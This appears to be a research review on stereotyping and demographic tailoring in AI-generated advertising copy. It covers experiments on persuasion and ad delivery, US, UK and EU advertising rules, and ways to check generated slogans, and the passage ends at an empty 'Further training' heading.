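*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports almost the opposite problem. With ordinary prompts, replacing a simulated person's whole demographic identity moved a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably towards the new group's real opinions. Differences in the models and prompts could explain the conflict. Chen and colleagues told their models to predict each answer "based only on this profile", which emphasises identity. A request for a slogan aimed at divorced people also emphasises identity, so Chen and colleagues' results are probably the better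 guide to targeted copy. When the audience is a minor detail in a long prompt, a model may barely respond to it.

### Less variety within each group

A model can also portray the members of a group as more alike than they are. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. The participants wrote free answers to questions about topics such as immigration or life as a woman in America, and the models answered as members of the same groups.

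Nearly every model gave less varied answers than people did, for nearly every group and measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. When they made GPT-4's output more random, the text became nonsensical before its ideas were as varied as people's.

Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to training, which rewards a model for predicting likely text. They also found that some answers resembled what outsiders imagine about a group more than what its members write. On political questions, this happened in 26 of 48 comparisons for women and 27 for Generation Z, probably because a phrase such as "as a woman" often appears in text about women by other people. The models date from 2023, so newer ones may do better, but Wang and colleagues expect the problem to persist as long as training works this way.

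Flattening can make groups look more different even if the model gets their averages right. Suppose two groups average 5.0 and 5.5 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in each. Group membership then explains 1% of the variation. If a model keeps the averages but reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, group membership explains 20%. An auditor should therefore report how much the slogans for each group vary, as well as the average difference between groups.

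### Facts, media and generated text

For age and gender, a model's output can be compared with both the facts and human media. Guilbeault and colleagues found no systematic age difference between women and men in census data on the American workforce. Yet women consistently appeared younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. In three collections of celebrity photographs with known ages, the women were between 3.3 and 6.5 years younger than the men on average. An earlier paper, *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the growing use of images online makes gender bias worse.

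In the 2025 paper, researchers had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations, changing only the applicant's name. Applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience than those with men's names. Compared with CVs written without a name, women's names lowered the age and men's names raised it, so the model was adjusting its text for both genders.

The model therefore distorted the facts, but apparently no more than people do. Participants who saw no pictures of occupations guessed that workers in jobs they considered female were 2.15 years younger than those in jobs they considered male. Celebrity photographs, CVs and guesses about occupations aren't directly comparable, so the figures can't establish a ranking. But they show that a model can exaggerate a real difference, or introduce a false one, without being more stereotyped than the culture it learned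 from.

Models may also answer accurately when asked about gender patterns but follow media patterns when they write. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared models with a survey of how people in four countries associate 22 roles with women and men. When asked directly, the models gave answers close to the survey's. When they wrote scripts or stories about people in those roles, the results shifted towards men by about half a step on the rating scale and approached the 75% male share found in film and television. The shift was significant in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili, but much smaller and not significant for stories in English about countries other than the United States.

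If advertising works similarly, a company can't check a model for stereotyped copy by asking it what women want from a savings account. The answer might be accurate even if the model's slogans still follow the conventions of old advertisements.

### The missing comparison with human advertisements

None of the three audits includes human-written texts for the same audiences. In the January preprint, Islam called the age patterns consistent with research on human communication but scored no human messages. Meguellati and colleagues compared human and generated advertisements but measured persuasion. Sagae and colleagues had sellers' and a model's descriptions of the same Amazon products but used different products for each group.

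The closest comparison that gave people and models similar prompts used children's stories. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes University of Washington research in which 1,300 people completed stories about talking animals. They made each animal male more often than female. Six models then completed similar stories 23,800 times. Of the models' characters, 57% were neutral or had no stated gender, 41% were male and 2% were female.

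How stereotyped the models' output was depends on the measure. They left most animals without a gender, but about 95% of the characters they gave a gender were male. The share of male characters also varied between models and was 65% for GPT-5.1 and 12% for Olmo 3. Similarly, a model writing advertisements might mention gender less often than human copywriters do, yet rely on a stereotype almost every time it mentions it.

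A direct test would give copywriters and a model the same facts about a savings account and ask both to write slogans aimed at women, at men and at no particular group. It should compare only first drafts, and the copywriters would have to work without AI. A survey of savers could then show which benefits each group wants.

The test would need many slogans because it compares the gender gap in human copy with the gender gap in the model's copy. With 100 slogans per gender from each source, the margin of error on the difference between the two gaps could be nearly 20 percentage points. With 400, it could still be about 10 points.

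An auditor of product descriptions could take most of the human copy from existing listings instead of commissioning it from copywriters. The auditor could give a model the product facts from Amazon listings that predate ChatGPT, then compare its descriptions with the sellers' own. Pessach and Poblete can't share their dataset, which comes from Amazon's internal catalogue, but they suggest a public collection of Amazon products for similar studies. Old listings would rarely describe the same jeans for both boys and girls, so the auditor would still have to commission those pairs.

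## What tailored and stereotyped messages do to readers

Suppose a bank advertises a savings account to a recently divorced woman with the slogan "Rebuild your nest egg after divorce". The slogan could persuade her to open the account, or it could annoy her because the bank treats her divorce as the most important thing about her. She might also never see it, because the platform's software predicts that other people are more likely to click. Researchers mostly study these effects in separate experiments, and a result for one is a poor guide to the others.

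### Two experiments from 2024

Hackenburg and Margetts tested demographic tailoring on 8,587 people in the United States. GPT-4 wrote each person a 200-word argument about one of four political issues. Some arguments used between one and nine details about the reader, such as age, gender, occupation or party. Others used no details about the reader, or incorrect ones. The table shows how much each kind of message raised support for the position, in percentage points, compared with people who read nothing.

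| Issue | Untailored | Tailored | Tailored to the wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| **Weighted average** | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

The untailored messages did slightly better on average, but the gap could easily be chance (*p* = 0.23). Calculated from that *p*-value, the plausible effect of tailoring ranges from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.8. Tailored messages did best on digital privacy, but messages with the wrong facts about the reader did equally well there, so knowing the reader can't have been the reason.

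Messages tailored to nine facts about the reader worked no better than messages tailored to one, and no single fact was clearly more effective than the others. Readers aged 46 and over responded more to the tailored messages than younger readers did. GPT-4 had instructions not to mention the reader's attributes, so these messages were much less explicit than "Savings made easy, man-style!"

Matz, Teeny and colleagues had more success in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), but they tailored messages to psychological traits such as personality and moral values instead of demographic groups. In seven small experiments with 1,788 participants in total, they used OpenAI's models to write health messages, appeals for climate action and advertisements for products such as iPhones. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were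 statistically significant.

Most of these tests compared messages written for different kinds of people, such as an iPhone advertisement for extraverts and one for introverts. If an extravert prefers the first, it may be unusually good, or the second may be unusually bad for her. Only the last experiment, with 297 people, compared tailored advertisements with generic ones. People who saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would spend $117 more on the trip, with a margin of error from about $5 to $230. The gain for Nike sneakers was $5 and not significant.

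These were also stated intentions, and nobody bought a trip. In another of the experiments, 320 people each saw only one iPhone advertisement. They found it more persuasive if it matched their personality, but a match didn't make them willing to pay significantly more for the phone.

Later results for personality are also mixed. Meguellati and colleagues found that generated advertisements aimed at people high in openness raised purchase intentions among matched readers (4.14 against 3.69), but those aimed at people high in neuroticism did not (3.77 against 4.15, a difference that could be due to chance). When personality tailoring does work, telling people about it may not help them resist. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings in three studies of political advertisements,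 and the tailored advertisements kept their advantage.

### Demographic tailoring since 2025

Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-4 each reader's marital status and income, which most other experiments leave out, along with age, gender, race, religion, occupation, education, location and politics. In two experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 people, GPT-4 argued against the reader's own view on immigration or schools. A single message moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, whether or not GPT-4 had tailored it.

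The experiments could reliably detect a difference of about 2 points, so they might have missed a gain of 1 point. Because the model received all the facts together, the results also can't isolate the effect of marital status or income. GPT-4 again had instructions not to mention the reader's characteristics, whereas slogans for divorced people often mention the divorce.

Caffier and colleagues measured real donations. Participants had a bonus of 10 cents, which they could keep or divide among six cancer charities after reading a post for each. GPT-4.5 and human writers had written versions of the posts for 24 demographic groups. In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus and generic posts 11.1% (*p* = 0.01). The difference is about a quarter of a cent, and since the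 charities shared one bonus, some of it might otherwise have gone to another charity.

Those donation figures combine human and generated posts, and in the second experiment the human writers were addressing people like themselves. The persuasiveness ratings can be separated by source. Readers in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost equally (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), but gave only 4.55 to its posts written for a very different kind of person. Human-written posts were not rated significantly lower when they were mismatched to the reader. This difference may arise because the model relies more on group identity than people do.

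Whether tailoring helps therefore depends on the outcome measured. For GPT-4.5's posts, tailoring lowered ratings when the description of the reader was wrong and didn't raise them when it was right, so by that measure it can never help overall. In the second experiment, a correct description raised donations by 2.6 percentage points and a wrong one lowered them by 0.1, so tailoring would increase donations overall even if the description fitted only 4% of readers. The mismatches were extreme, though. An older, religious, conservative man might get a post written for a young, secular, left-wing woman. A woman who just doesn't fit a stereotype about women may react less strongly.

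El Fraihi and colleagues tested generated advertisements on people using Meta's platforms rather than on survey participants. The advertisements promoted a *Guardian* article about a difficult hiking trail in Corsica to four British audiences. To tailor the text, the models changed the tone or form of address ("Men, conquer Europe's toughest trek!"), added a theme they associated with the audience, or stressed details from the article that might suit that audience. The table shows the percentage of people reached who liked, shared or otherwise interacted with each version.

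| Version | Women | Men | Aged 18–24 | Aged 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 26 | 21 | 24 | 13 |
| Untailored text | 21 | 22 | 20 | 19 |
| Tailored tone or address | 27 | 20 | 26 | 14 |
| Added theme | 26 | 24 | 22 | 20 |
| Selected details | 25 | 21 | 21 | 19 |

El Fraihi and colleagues conclude that tailoring brought no consistent benefit. Their statistical model compares each version with the picture alone, but an advertiser would probably want to know whether tailored text beats untailored text. Text with a tailored tone did 6 points better than untailored text among women and young adults, and 5 points worse among people over 55. Each of these gaps would be statistically significant by itself, but none would be after correcting for the twelve comparisons in the table. Among women and young adults, the untailored text also did worse than the picture alone, so tailoring may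 only have offset the harm from adding text.

Meta's testing tool makes it harder to draw firm conclusions. It splits an audience between versions, but the delivery software then directs each version toward the people in its part of the audience who are most likely to respond. The tailored versions usually cost less per interaction (10 cents rather than 13 for the best one aimed at young adults), so an advertiser who checks only the cost may conclude that tailoring works.

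### When the model can talk back

The largest experiments on personalisation tested conversations with chatbots, which, unlike slogans, can respond to the reader. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 models. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64. The simplest method gave the models the person's own opinion on the issue and the reasons for it, which is much more information than a demographic label. Still, no method in any of the three studies added more than 1 point.

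Having a conversation at all made a much bigger difference. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message from it, and for GPT-4.5 the figure was 52%.

According to *Tailored Truths*, which summarises *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, models in that paper's debates were about 80% more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographic details. This is a relative increase, so it isn't directly comparable with a gain of 0.43 percentage points. For example, an effect that grew from 1 point to 1.8 would also have grown by 80%. Neither result is a good estimate of the effect of tailoring a ten-word slogan.

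### Being addressed as a member of a group

Even a persuasive message may irritate the people it describes. *Calculators for Women* (Kim, Barasz and colleagues, 2023) found that people avoided a product labelled for a marginalised group they belonged to when the label evoked a stereotype about that group. A calculator "for women", for example, can suggest that women struggle with ordinary ones. Some experiments concerned women and others racial minorities. The paper attributes this avoidance to "categorization threat", the feeling that someone has reduced you to a single identity against your will.

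That research did not test generated copy, but "Savings made beautiful. Empowering women, one dollar at a time!" seems likely to cause the same problem, because it names the group and may remind readers of the stereotype that women are bad with money. A slogan for men might offend less, because there is no equally familiar stereotype of men as poor savers.

The reaction is weaker when a product addresses several groups at once, according to Esade's *Calculators for women?*, an account of the same research. Kim, writing for UVA Darden School of Business, also suggests appealing to a specific, practical need. For example, a bank could advertise an account for rebuilding savings after a large expense. The ad would apply to many divorced people without telling them that they need to rebuild their lives.

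How openly a message defines the reader also matters. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* describes studies in which indirect references to identities such as parent or sports fan attracted customers. When messages spelled out how to express the identity, people preferred products that ignored identity. The researchers attribute this to people wanting to feel that they define themselves.

Readers may also object to the targeting itself. Columbia Business School reports on fourteen experiments with 9,399 participants, and two Facebook tests with 513,151 people, on ads that consumers could easily tell were targeted at their identity. Consumers thought less of the advertiser when the targeted trait had little to do with the product and when it was something they couldn't change, such as race. This suggests that mentioning age in a pension ad should cause less offence than mentioning gender in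 an ad for an ordinary savings account. It also suggests that discreet tailoring avoids this reaction.

El Fraihi and colleagues asked 800 people, 200 from each audience, to choose among the hiking advertisements. The version that named the reader's gender was the least popular with both men and women. It was the most appealing version for 8.5% of men and 13.4% of women, while 41.8% of each chose the untailored text. The untailored text was competing with three tailored versions, which about half of the men and half of the women chose between them, so the result doesn't mean that most people rejected tailoring.

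Older people answered differently. Only 14.5% of those over 55 preferred the untailored text, and 22.5% preferred a version that began "Fellow adventurers (55+)". But 37.5% chose that version when asked what would appeal to people like them. They seem to have expected other older people to enjoy being addressed by age more than they did. In the live test, this advertisement had a lower response rate than the untailored one, so a company that asks a focus group what "older customers" want could be misled.

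This advertisement invites people over 55 to "conquer" a mountain trail. It mentions their age but doesn't demean them, so the results can't show how older readers would react to copy that portrays them as frail or confused.

A gendered message can also put off people it doesn't address. In *Is Eco-Friendly Unmanly?*, Brough, Wilkie and colleagues (2016) argue that both women and men associate green behaviour with femininity, and that this may lead some men to avoid it. If a model writes warm, domestic copy for an environmentally friendly product, it could strengthen that association among men who see it.

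Click data can be used to check what people say they dislike. The review *Online Behavioral Advertising* (2025) describes a 2015 study of Facebook advertisements in which targeting by interest alone raised the click-through rate, while targeting by interest, age, gender and location lowered it. But very close personalisation can also succeed. In another 2015 study, banner advertisements showing items from a shopper's own cart got more clicks than those showing items the shopper had only looked at. The cart items reflected what the person had chosen, whereas age and gender indicate only what kind of person might be interested.

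### How wording changes who sees an offer

An advertisement's text affects who sees it, even if the advertiser sets no targeting. When a person opens Instagram, Meta's software compares the advertisements it could show, using each advertiser's bid, a prediction of whether they will respond, and an assessment of quality. The prediction depends partly on the text, so wording alone can change the mix of women and men who see the advertisement.

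El Fraihi and colleagues measured this effect with the same hiking texts. They made the advertisements available to anyone in the United Kingdom, gave each version the same budget and ran 30 identical copies of each version for 12 hours. The table shows the intended group's share of the people reached. The figures for women include everyone Meta did not count as male.

| Group the text was written for | Picture only | Tailored tone or address | Added theme | Selected details |
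|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 37.4% | 45.6% | 41.1% | 41.3% |
| Men | 62.7% | 64.2% | 62.4% | 61.9% |
| Aged 18–24 | 40.9% | 41.1% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| Aged 55+ | 14.1% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |

The largest shifts towards the intended group were about 8 percentage points, for women and for young adults. The experiment had no untailored text, so part of a shift could come from adding any text to the picture. Comparing the texts written for women and for men avoids this problem. When the tone or address was tailored, women made up 45.6% of the audience for the women's text and 35.8% for the men's. This gap of nearly 10 points must come from the wording or from chance variation in delivery, and chance is unlikely because each text reached more than 4,000 people.

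For older people, two of the three kinds of tailoring backfired. For the same budget, the picture alone reached roughly 530 people over 55, while the text that addressed them by age reached about 390. El Fraihi and colleagues suggest that the software already associated the article with younger people and predicted from the age cues that the advertisement would interest fewer users. They couldn't inspect the software, so this is a guess. They also used only one text for each kind of tailoring, and a different text for older readers might have done better.

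A bank might offer new customers a higher interest rate and ask a model for a version of its ad aimed at retired people. The bank would exclude nobody, and the text might be polite. But if delivery changed as it did for the hiking article, the share of older people in the audience would fall by more than 40%, and many retired savers would never learn about the rate, which would be an allocational harm.

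The size of that harm is still hypothetical because the experiment advertised a newspaper article that anyone could read. Uneven delivery was already a known risk, though. El Fraihi and colleagues cite earlier audits in which the race or gender of the people pictured in an advertisement changed who saw it, and their own results show that a few generated words can also change who sees it.

### From wording to choices

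Generated wording can affect sales. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments in online retail, including one on titles for Google advertisements. The share of visitors who made a purchase rose by 1.85% in relative terms, from roughly 4.4% to 4.5%, for products in less concentrated markets, but did not clearly change for products in more concentrated markets. This comparison is between kinds of product, so it is not evidence about the effects of tailoring copy to women or to people on low incomes.

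Matz and colleagues cite earlier research in which psychologically matched messages encouraged saving. This supports a link between wording and financial behaviour, but those messages were matched to personality rather than demographic group. None of the demographic experiments described here advertised a savings account, and the closest any came to a financial choice was the division of a 10-cent bonus.

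The harm that Yilmaz and Ashqar fear for poorer readers depends on three steps: slogans for them must contain fewer financial terms, the readers must learn less as a result, and they must then choose a worse account or none. Yilmaz and Ashqar examined only the first step, with contradictory results, and assumed the other two.

Islam's Persuasion Bias Index measures wording, not persuasion, so a higher score for men doesn't show that the messages would persuade men more. Kelly and colleagues counted calls to action on eBay but not the sales that followed. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* also distinguishes a model's ability to tailor false health claims to different groups from the persuasiveness of the tailored claims, which researchers have to measure separately.

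A message that changes how readers feel may not change what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations. A woman could resent a bank's slogan and still open an account there because the interest rate is good.

The benefit to readers is also mostly an assumption. Clicks, donations and willingness to pay measure whether a message worked for the sender. If a slogan about fresh starts persuades a divorced woman to open an account that pays less interest than her current one, an advertiser would count it as a success. To find out whether tailoring helps readers, researchers could offer people several accounts with different rates and conditions, and check whether more of them choose the account that suits their finances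 when the slogans are tailored.

Representational harm is harder to test this way because it builds up over many messages, and the experiments here mostly showed people only one or a few. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. A single deliberate argument can therefore have a lasting effect, but the study didn't test what years of stereotyped advertisements would do to people who barely notice them.

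## Advertising rules, and ways to check and correct generated copy

Rules on advertising to particular groups usually cover either an advertisement's wording or who sees it. The rules below differ in which groups they protect, and none of them forbids a company from writing different slogans for women and men.

| Rule | Covers wording | Covers targeting | Which of gender, age, marital status and income |
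|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Yes, if readers would expect worse treatment | Hardly, since July 2026 | Gender, age, marital status |
| US housing law | Yes | Yes | Gender (also whether a household has children) |
| UK rule on gender stereotypes | Yes | No | Gender |
| EU Digital Services Act | No | Yes | Age, for under-18s only |
| EU AI Act | Only if significant harm is likely | Only if significant harm is likely | Age, and economic hardship |

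### US credit advertising

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally prohibited discrimination based only on sex and marital status. Congress added age, race, religion and other characteristics in 1976. The act doesn't prohibit discrimination based on low income, but it does bar lenders from discriminating against applicants because their income comes from public assistance.

The Act protects people who apply for credit, so a lender could get around it by discouraging them from applying, for example with a sign reading "Credit available only to applicants under age 65". Regulation B, which implements the Act, therefore also restricts what lenders tell prospective applicants.

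The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, narrowed this restriction in April 2026. Previously, lenders could not make any statement that would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited basis such as sex, from applying. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a statement is now illegal only if the lender "knows or should know" that it would lead a reasonable person to believe the lender would refuse them, or offer worse terms, because of a protected characteristic. Pictures and videos count as statements.

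The official commentary used to cover advertising that expressed, implied or suggested a discriminatory preference, but it now covers only advertising that expresses one. Consumer advocates objected that discouragement is often implied. Most of the stereotypes in generated copy are implied too, as in "Savings made beautiful", which doesn't state any view of women.

The new rule also gives lenders more freedom in targeting. Under the rule, encouraging one group to apply can't count as discouraging people outside the message's intended audience, and a decision about where to advertise doesn't count as a statement. The CFPB acknowledges that lenders may leave some groups out of their campaigns and that some consumers may not hear about every lender's products as a result, but it argues that targeted advertising can also reach qualified borrowers who would otherwise not have known about a product.

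The CFPB also removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be illegal if it put a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage without a sufficient business reason. A bank whose ad-delivery software happens to advertise a credit card mostly to men now faces less legal risk under the Act. The bank could still be liable if it deliberately used neutral criteria as stand-ins for sex.

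The summary on the CFPB's website, *12 CFR Part 1002*, describes the narrowed rule as focusing on "statements of intent to discriminate". The regulation is somewhat broader because it includes the words "or should know". Some lenders asked the CFPB to delete those words, but it refused, adding that a creditor "cannot feign ignorance of the statement's effect". A bank that publishes thousands of generated slogans without reading them would probably struggle to argue that it couldn't have known what they implied.

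The amended regulation has been in force since July 21, 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in May didn't ask the court to suspend it, and both sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second lawsuit on October 29, on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. These plaintiffs argue that the old rule stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities in their marketing. If either lawsuit succeeds, a court could restore the old, broader rule.

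### US housing advertising

Housing law is stricter about wording. The U.S. Code's *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices* forbids any sale or rental advertisement that "indicates any preference, limitation, or discrimination" based on sex, familial status (mainly having children under 18) and several other characteristics. Marital status, age and income aren't on the list, so a generated line such as "ideal for a childless professional" is much riskier than "ideal for newlyweds".

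A federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw also covers targeting: it forbids advertisers to choose media or locations that deny parts of the market information about housing because of a protected characteristic. *FHEO Guidance on Advertising through Digital Platforms* (2024), from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), explained how the law applied to automated targeting and delivery. HUD has since withdrawn that guidance, effective September 17, 2025, as it announced in its *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026).

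The underlying law hasn't changed, and people can still sue within two years, but advertisers no longer have official advice on how it applies to software that decides who sees a listing. *Next Steps For Fair Housing Enforcement As HUD Backs Out* (Rusovki and Silver, 2026) reports that in January 2026 HUD also proposed dropping its regulation on disparate impact, the housing equivalent of the effects test.

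### The UK rule on gender stereotypes

Only the British rule is directly about stereotypes. Since June 14, 2019, advertisements may not contain gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm, or serious or widespread offence, according to *harm and offence gender stereotypes* from the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). The ASA, the industry's self-regulatory body, can have an advertisement withdrawn but can't fine the advertiser. A related body, the Committee of Advertising Practice, introduced the rule after the ASA concluded in a review that some stereotypes affect how people think they should look and behave. The ASA's *International Women's Day 2026* (2026) confirms that the rule still applies.

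The law firm Osborne Clarke describes a case in which a complainant argued that an online seller's advertisement suggested women were less skilled than men at DIY. The seller replied that it had only meant to show that the product was easy for beginners, but the ASA upheld the complaint. A company that publishes an AI-generated slogan might offer a similar defence, and this ruling suggests that good intentions wouldn't be enough.

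The rule is harder to apply to differences that show up only across many texts. Suppose a bank's slogans mention investment returns in 40% of versions for men and 10% of versions for women. Each slogan could be harmless by itself, and a reader who complained would have seen only one of them. The ASA would need to compare many versions, as auditors do, but it usually starts from a complaint about one advertisement.

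### EU limits on profiling and exploitation

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024. It forbids them to show advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health, religion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. Gender, marital status and income don't count as sensitive, though marital data can in some cases, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that a spouse's name can indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation. Platforms also may not use profiling to advertise to people they know to be minors, but neither ban covers how an advertisement is worded.

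Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It might cover a system that finds people in debt and writes each of them a pitch for a ruinous loan, but it wouldn't cover a clumsy slogan about savings.

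A 2004 EU directive requires equal treatment of women and men in access to goods and services, but it expressly excludes the content of media and advertising. A separate EU directive bans television and video-service commercials that promote discrimination on grounds including sex and age. Individual countries may have stricter rules.

### Credit-card slogans for married and divorced women

Suppose a US bank asks a model for credit-card slogans and emails these two invented results to its customers.

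The ad for married women reads "Earn 3% back on the family shop. Limits up to $15,000," while the ad for divorced women reads "Rebuild your credit after divorce. Start small with a $500 limit."

The first slogan assumes that a married woman does the family's shopping, but gives her no reason to expect worse treatment, so it is probably legal. "Rebuild your credit after divorce" is condescending to a woman whose credit is excellent, but it encourages her to apply. The $500 limit is the risky part, since a reasonable reader could conclude that the bank offers divorced women less because they are divorced. The bank wrote both slogans, so it should have noticed this. The bank could reply that the second slogan advertises a starter card open to anyone. The CFPB leaves such disputes to whoever decides the facts of the case.

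If the bank actually set lower limits because of divorce, it would be breaking the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself, whatever the slogans said.

If the bank deletes the second sentence of the divorced women's slogan, the legal problem mostly disappears, because a missing fact is unlikely to make a reader think that the bank would treat her worse. But divorced women then learn nothing about limits or rewards, while married women still learn about both. Auditors worry about this kind of omission.

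The bank could also email only the married women. Before July 2026, a regulator might have treated this as discouraging the others. Now the choice of audience isn't a statement, and a divorced woman who never applied would find it hard to bring a claim. If the bank instead put "The card for married women" on its home page, the line would be aimed at the general public and could express a policy of exclusion.

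A card reserved for divorced women would fall under different rules from a slogan inviting them to apply. Lenders can sometimes run a special programme for people who would otherwise be refused credit, but since July 2026 a for-profit lender can't use sex to decide who is eligible for one.

The bank may not know who is divorced. Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking about marital status when someone applies for an unsecured card in her own name, except in states where spouses share property by law. The bank might have to buy the information or estimate it with a model, and some married women would then get the slogan about divorce.

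US housing law doesn't apply to an ordinary credit card. In Britain, the ASA would consider whether the line about the family shop was a harmful gender stereotype, but it seems too mild to be one. In the EU, the Digital Services Act generally doesn't stop advertisers from targeting people by marital status. The AI Act would matter only if the bank exploited the women's financial difficulties in a way likely to cause them significant harm.

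### Why a savings slogan may fall outside credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B cover credit transactions. A savings account customer is in effect lending money to the bank, so a savings account ad that says "Rebuild your nest egg after divorce" normally falls outside both. They would apply if the ad also promoted credit, such as an overdraft or a loan secured by the savings.

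Other US rules still apply, including the Truth in Savings Act, which prohibits misleading or inaccurate advertisements for deposit accounts. In the savings audit, ChatGPT invented a "Bachelor's Degree Special" that was not in the prompt. If a bank published that copy without having such an offer, the false offer would be a bigger legal problem than the stereotype. State laws may also apply to the account itself. California, for example, requires businesses to serve customers equally regardless of sex or marital status, so paying married savers a higher rate would be risky there.

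US law therefore protects customers more from discouraging credit-card advertisements than from equally stereotyped savings advertisements. A bank that wants to avoid stereotypes in both has to do its own checks on the copy.

### Telling the model to avoid stereotypes

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. The marketing managers Fox and Schuster interviewed recommended stating the gender, age and cultural background the output should show. Fox and Schuster conclude that precise prompts significantly reduce the risk of bias, but they didn't measure any outputs, so this is the opinion of practitioners. In the purchase-history experiment by Luca and colleagues, models told to avoid stereotypes continued to guess gender almost as before.

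Telling a model not to discriminate can also make it overcorrect. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked an early Anthropic model which students a law professor should admit to a class, using prompts that were identical except for race. Without added instructions, the model favoured white students by about 3 percentage points. When told not to discriminate and to reason step by step first, it favoured Black students by about 7 points.

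In another test by Ganguli and colleagues, the model chose pronouns for people in various occupations. Depending on the instruction, its choices either followed the real proportions of women and men in each job or ignored them. They don't claim that either is right. An advertiser has to make the same choice, because "avoid stereotypes" doesn't specify whether to mention career breaks equally often to women and men or in proportion to how many of each take them.

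A model trained to treat everyone alike may ignore differences that matter. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on questions where the right answer sometimes depends on the group, for example because the law treats groups differently. It found that existing ways of reducing bias could backfire on such questions. In advertising, the equivalent mistake would be to remove a pension deadline from copy for 60-year-olds because it mentions age.

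A more specific instruction may avoid some of these problems. The bank could require every version to include the interest rate, the fee and the credit limit, and ask the model to vary only the opening line. A reviewer can check in seconds whether the model complied, which is much easier than checking whether a text is free of stereotypes.

### Removing the attribute

If marital status has nothing to do with how a card works, the bank can leave it out of the prompt. The evidence for this is better, because blocking financial information removed most of the price gap between richer and poorer users in tests by Priyanshu and colleagues. The bank would also have to remove clues to marital status, such as a recent change of surname.

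Generic copy loses relevance, and the effect of this can vary even within one study. In the charity experiments by Caffier and colleagues, going back to generic posts would have done no harm in the first experiment but would have reduced donations in the second. For the hiking advertisements, untailored text did better than age-related greetings among people over 55.

An advertiser can often keep an ad relevant by naming a need instead of a group. "Move your savings out of a joint account in ten minutes" would be useful to many divorced people, and also to a widow or a couple who have decided to keep their money separate. A test could compare this line with one about divorce and a generic one.

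### Review by a person or a second model

The managers in Fox and Schuster said teamwork was the most effective way to filter out bias. People working alone with AI are more likely to let a stereotype through. One manager at first accepted a generated picture of a "young, slim, pretty, blonde, white woman" as completely natural, and only later saw a problem. The same manager also described time pressure, saying that the job pays for one minute of work, not eight hours.

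Experienced reviewers can also disagree with the regulator. CMS's *ASA wipes out cleaning ad showing harmful gender stereotypes* describes a television advertisement for an electric scrubber. The ASA had ruled against an earlier version in 2021, so the company added a male presenter using the product. Clearcast, which checks British television advertisements before broadcast, thought the new version complied with the rules. A viewer complained that it still showed only women in a stereotypical role, and the ASA ruled against this version too.

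Reviewers also need clear instructions. In the eBay audit, annotators flagged far too many descriptions, partly because they had misunderstood their instructions. Checking copy with a second model is fast and cheap, but that model may have the same biases as the first if both learned from similar text.

Even an accurate reviewer will flag a lot of harmless copy if problems are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 slogans are stereotyped, and the reviewer catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It will flag 18 stereotyped slogans and 98 harmless ones, so only about one in six flagged slogans is stereotyped. It would be better to have a person check all 116 than to delete them, which would make the copy blander for little benefit.

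Reviewers should also see the versions for different groups side by side. Someone who reads only "Rebuild your credit after divorce" can't tell that the version for married women mentions the rewards and the credit limit.

### Further training

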